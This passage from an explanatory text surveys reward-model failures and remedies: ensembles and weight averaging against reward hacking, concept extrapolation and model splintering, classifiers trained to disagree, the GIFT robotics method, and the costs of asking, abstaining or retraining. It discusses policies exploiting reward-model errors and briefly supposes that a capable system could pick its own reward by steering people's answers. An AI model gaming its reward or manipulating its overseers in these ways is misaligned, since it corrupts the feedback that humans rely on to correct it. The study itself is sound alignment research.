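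An automatic judge preferred summaries from a policy trained with *WARM* to those from a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, but did not raise the best quality the policy reached. The work on weight averaging also conflicts with the work on ensembles, because weight averaging needs the shared pretraining that made ensemble members err together.

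*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy optimised against the average of n independently trained reward models approaches the policy that their expected score would produce, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If each model overrates needless apologies by 2 points and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 25 models reduces that standard deviation to 0.2 but leaves the shared 2-point error unchanged. The paper also shows that the damage grows exponentially with the error divided by the strength of the KL penalty.

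Ensemble members can share most of a language model to save computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member small trainable additions throughout the network worked better against reward hacking than giving each a separate final layer. General caution during training is not a dependable substitute for diversity among ensemble members. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), keeping a policy closer to its starting point while it learns from fixed data can make reward hacking worse once the policy starts learning from its own outputs.

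### When the feature itself comes apart

In all these examples it was clear what an apology was, and only its value was in doubt. Suppose the assistant now writes to suppliers on a user's behalf. In its training conversations, apologising meant expressing regret, admitting fault and speaking for itself. A letter to a supplier can express regret without admitting fault, and admitting fault may cost the user money. The training data do not show which of the three parts people liked, because they always occurred together.

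Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes it as a shift in features or concepts as the world changes. Its proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to a more general one. One example, from the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is extending the concept of mass after learning about special relativity.

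Armstrong's formal version compares an old description of the world with a finer one. Let q(e) be the old description of a situation e. A reward R* on the finer description extends the old reward R if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every situation the old description covered. The reward splinters when R has several natural extensions that differ on new situations.

For example, suppose the training objects are red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs, and the reward counts the red ones. Counting the smooth ones or the cubes would fit equally well, as would any weighted mixture whose weights add up to 1. These extensions disagree on the first red, furry cube. The extensions have to be "natural" because "count red objects, except this one" is always a possible extension too. Armstrong relies on simplicity to exclude it, but does not settle on a precise way to measure it.

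One proposal is for the system to generate several ways of extending its reward to new situations, then either choose cautiously among them or ask for clarification. A system trained on videos of happy people might generate two candidate rewards, R₁ for making people happy and R₂ for making videos of happy people. One cautious choice is to maximise log R₁ + log R₂, which becomes very low if either reward is near zero. If the system can divide a fixed budget between the two aims and each reward is proportional to its share, it will spend half on each. People would be much better off than if the system pursued only R₂, but half the budget would go on useless videos.

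Armstrong also suggests a way to measure how serious a dispute is:

Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r).

Here f(r) is the weight given to candidate reward r, and m is the highest expected value the system can achieve under a given reward. For the three apology models with equal weights, the best achievable scores are 1, 0 and 0, which average one third, while the best score under the averaged model is 0, so the result is one third. If the weights are probabilities, this is also how much learning the right model before replying would raise the score on average, so a question that would reveal the right model is worth asking if it lowers the score by less than a third of a point.

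### Objections to concept extrapolation

Some readers questioned whether splintering is a separate problem. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat, even though none of its features has changed. One critic therefore distinguished two problems. A system can encounter unfamiliar situations, which calls for better monitoring of the environment, or it can revise its own concepts, which calls for limits on the revision. Armstrong replied that solving either problem may help with the other. Another reader asked what splintering adds to underspecification, the known problem that many models fit the same data.

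A more practical objection is that no measure of uncertainty will catch every dangerous case. Armstrong accepts that detection is a matter of degree. But his plan also depends on asking good questions, and a critic doubted that anyone knows how to program a system to do this for abstract concepts. A system can show a person two pictures, but it may have no way to display an internal concept that has no name. The system could work out what to ask if it already aimed to learn what people want, but its questions would then depend on that aim and couldn't serve as an independent check on it.

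Armstrong adds that a very capable system might predict how each possible question would influence the answer, and so in effect choose its own reward. He also distinguishes preferences that people have but have not expressed from preferences that are undefined in the new situation. More feedback helps with unexpressed preferences, but when preferences are undefined, someone has to decide, and the decision may depend on how the question is asked.

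### Training models to differ on purpose

Ordinary ensembles rely on chance to make their members different. Developers can instead train two classifiers to fit the same labelled data while penalising them for agreeing on unlabelled data from the new setting:

loss = error of A + error of B + k · (agreement between A and B on the unlabelled data).

Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. If the unlabelled pictures show cows on sand, the penalty encourages one classifier to use the animal and the other to use the ground. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling only a few of the pictures on which they disagree.

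A medical example shows why this could help. A classifier of chest X-rays seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs until analysis showed that it was detecting chest drains, which treat the condition. A second classifier that used the lung itself would have exposed the problem by disagreeing with the first on X-rays of untreated patients. The coin game has a similar pair of rules, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end".

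These cases show that the rival rules exist, but they are weaker evidence that a penalty on agreement would find them. Two classifiers could avoid the penalty by responding differently to a picture's brightness while both still relied on the ground. The penalty can also do harm when both rules give the right answer. If every unlabelled picture showed a cow on grass, it would push one of the two classifiers towards a wrong answer. For apologies, the unlabelled data would have to include complaints about imagined mistakes. Ordinary traffic may contain some, even if developers don't know which they are.

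### Carrying an intention over to new objects

GIFT, the robotics method of Amin and colleagues, leaves the learned reward unchanged and redescribes the new situation so that the reward applies. A language model, GPT-4o, compares movements that a person preferred with ordinary movements in the same scenes and infers the person's intention, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters an unfamiliar object, the language model either matches it to a training object with the same role or labels it a distractor. Moulding clay, for example, matches a paintbrush, so the robot scores the scene as if the clay were a paintbrush, without changing any positions.

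The tests of GIFT covered four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. The baselines were matching by appearance, matching by verbal description, and the same language model without the inferred intention. Each method was scored on how often its reward picked the movement the person would prefer, over 250 pairs of movements per scene. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% when packing a backpack or storing items in a drawer, and by 7% when placing a mug or sweeping up a spill. The simpler methods made errors such as matching a toothbrush to a paintbrush. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

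GIFT assumes that the intention stays the same and that objects with the same role deserve the same reward. A tablet with a stylus is an art supply, but a reward learned from paintbrushes would not make the robot careful about dropping it. GIFT treats objects outside the intention as distractors, even if the person would want them kept out of the bag. The method therefore applies a known valence to new objects and has no obvious way to detect that the valence has reversed.

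The approach also uses the language model's common sense to settle what the demonstrations leave open. If it inferred an intention from apologies after real mistakes, both "be polite" and "take responsibility for errors" would fit the demonstrations, but only "take responsibility for errors" would rule out apologising for an imagined mistake.

Amin and colleagues prove that if the reward changes smoothly with similarity, the matched score differs from the unmatched score by at most a constant times the total dissimilarity. This limit on the error from matching does not address this risk. The unmatched score comes from applying the learned reward directly to the new object, and they acknowledge that this score may be arbitrary, so a matched score close to it can still be wrong.

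GIFT proposes asking the user further questions as future work, since by its own account the method does not yet calibrate its confidence or abstain. The method already has the language model list three possible intentions in order of likelihood. It could ask the user when these intentions would lead to different matches for a new object.

### Acting, abstaining, asking and retraining

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If an error has probability p and would cause a loss L, and asking a question causes a loss c, then asking a reliable person is worthwhile when p · L is greater than c. Suppose c is 5 units. A question is never worth asking to avoid a needless apology with a loss of 1 unit, but it is worth asking to avoid an irreversible mistake with a loss of 10,000 units whenever the probability of that mistake exceeds 1 in 2,000.

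Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests, and acting on its score would cause a severe error in 10 of them. A detector flags 9 of these 10, along with 5% of the other requests. Each question adds a loss of 5 units, and each abstention adds 20 because the user goes without help. The table shows the total losses, rounded, if people always answer correctly.

| Policy | If a severe error costs 10,000 | If a severe error costs 100,000 |
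|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Abstain when flagged | 110,000 | 200,000 |
| Ask when flagged | 35,000 | 125,000 |
| Always ask | 500,000 | 500,000 |

When errors cause smaller losses, abstaining is slightly worse than always acting, because nearly all the 5,000 flagged requests were harmless. Once a single error causes a loss of more than about 475,000, asking every time gives the lowest total loss, because the detector misses one case.

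The figures for asking are optimistic. Only about one flagged request in 560 is dangerous, so reviewers may stop reading carefully. If they caught only half of the nine dangerous requests, the cost of asking when flagged would rise from 35,000 to 80,000 in the first column. Reviewers may also lack the facts they need, like a judge who does not know whether the sum was right.

Abstaining is safe only when the default action is safe. An assistant that is unsure whether to include an apology can leave it out with little harm, but a robot that stops while holding a full cup above a laptop could still spill it.

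Retraining makes sense when the same kind of case keeps coming up. If complaints about imagined mistakes made up 1% of the requests, asking about each would cost 5,000 units, while 100 votes would cost 500 and could teach the reward model how to score the rest. The saving has to cover the training and new tests, since retraining may change the model's scores on other cases. Retraining also comes too late to prevent the first severe error. Before collecting any votes on the letter to the supplier, the developer would have to decide what the judges should compare, because a label for "apology" would still mix regret with an admission of fault.
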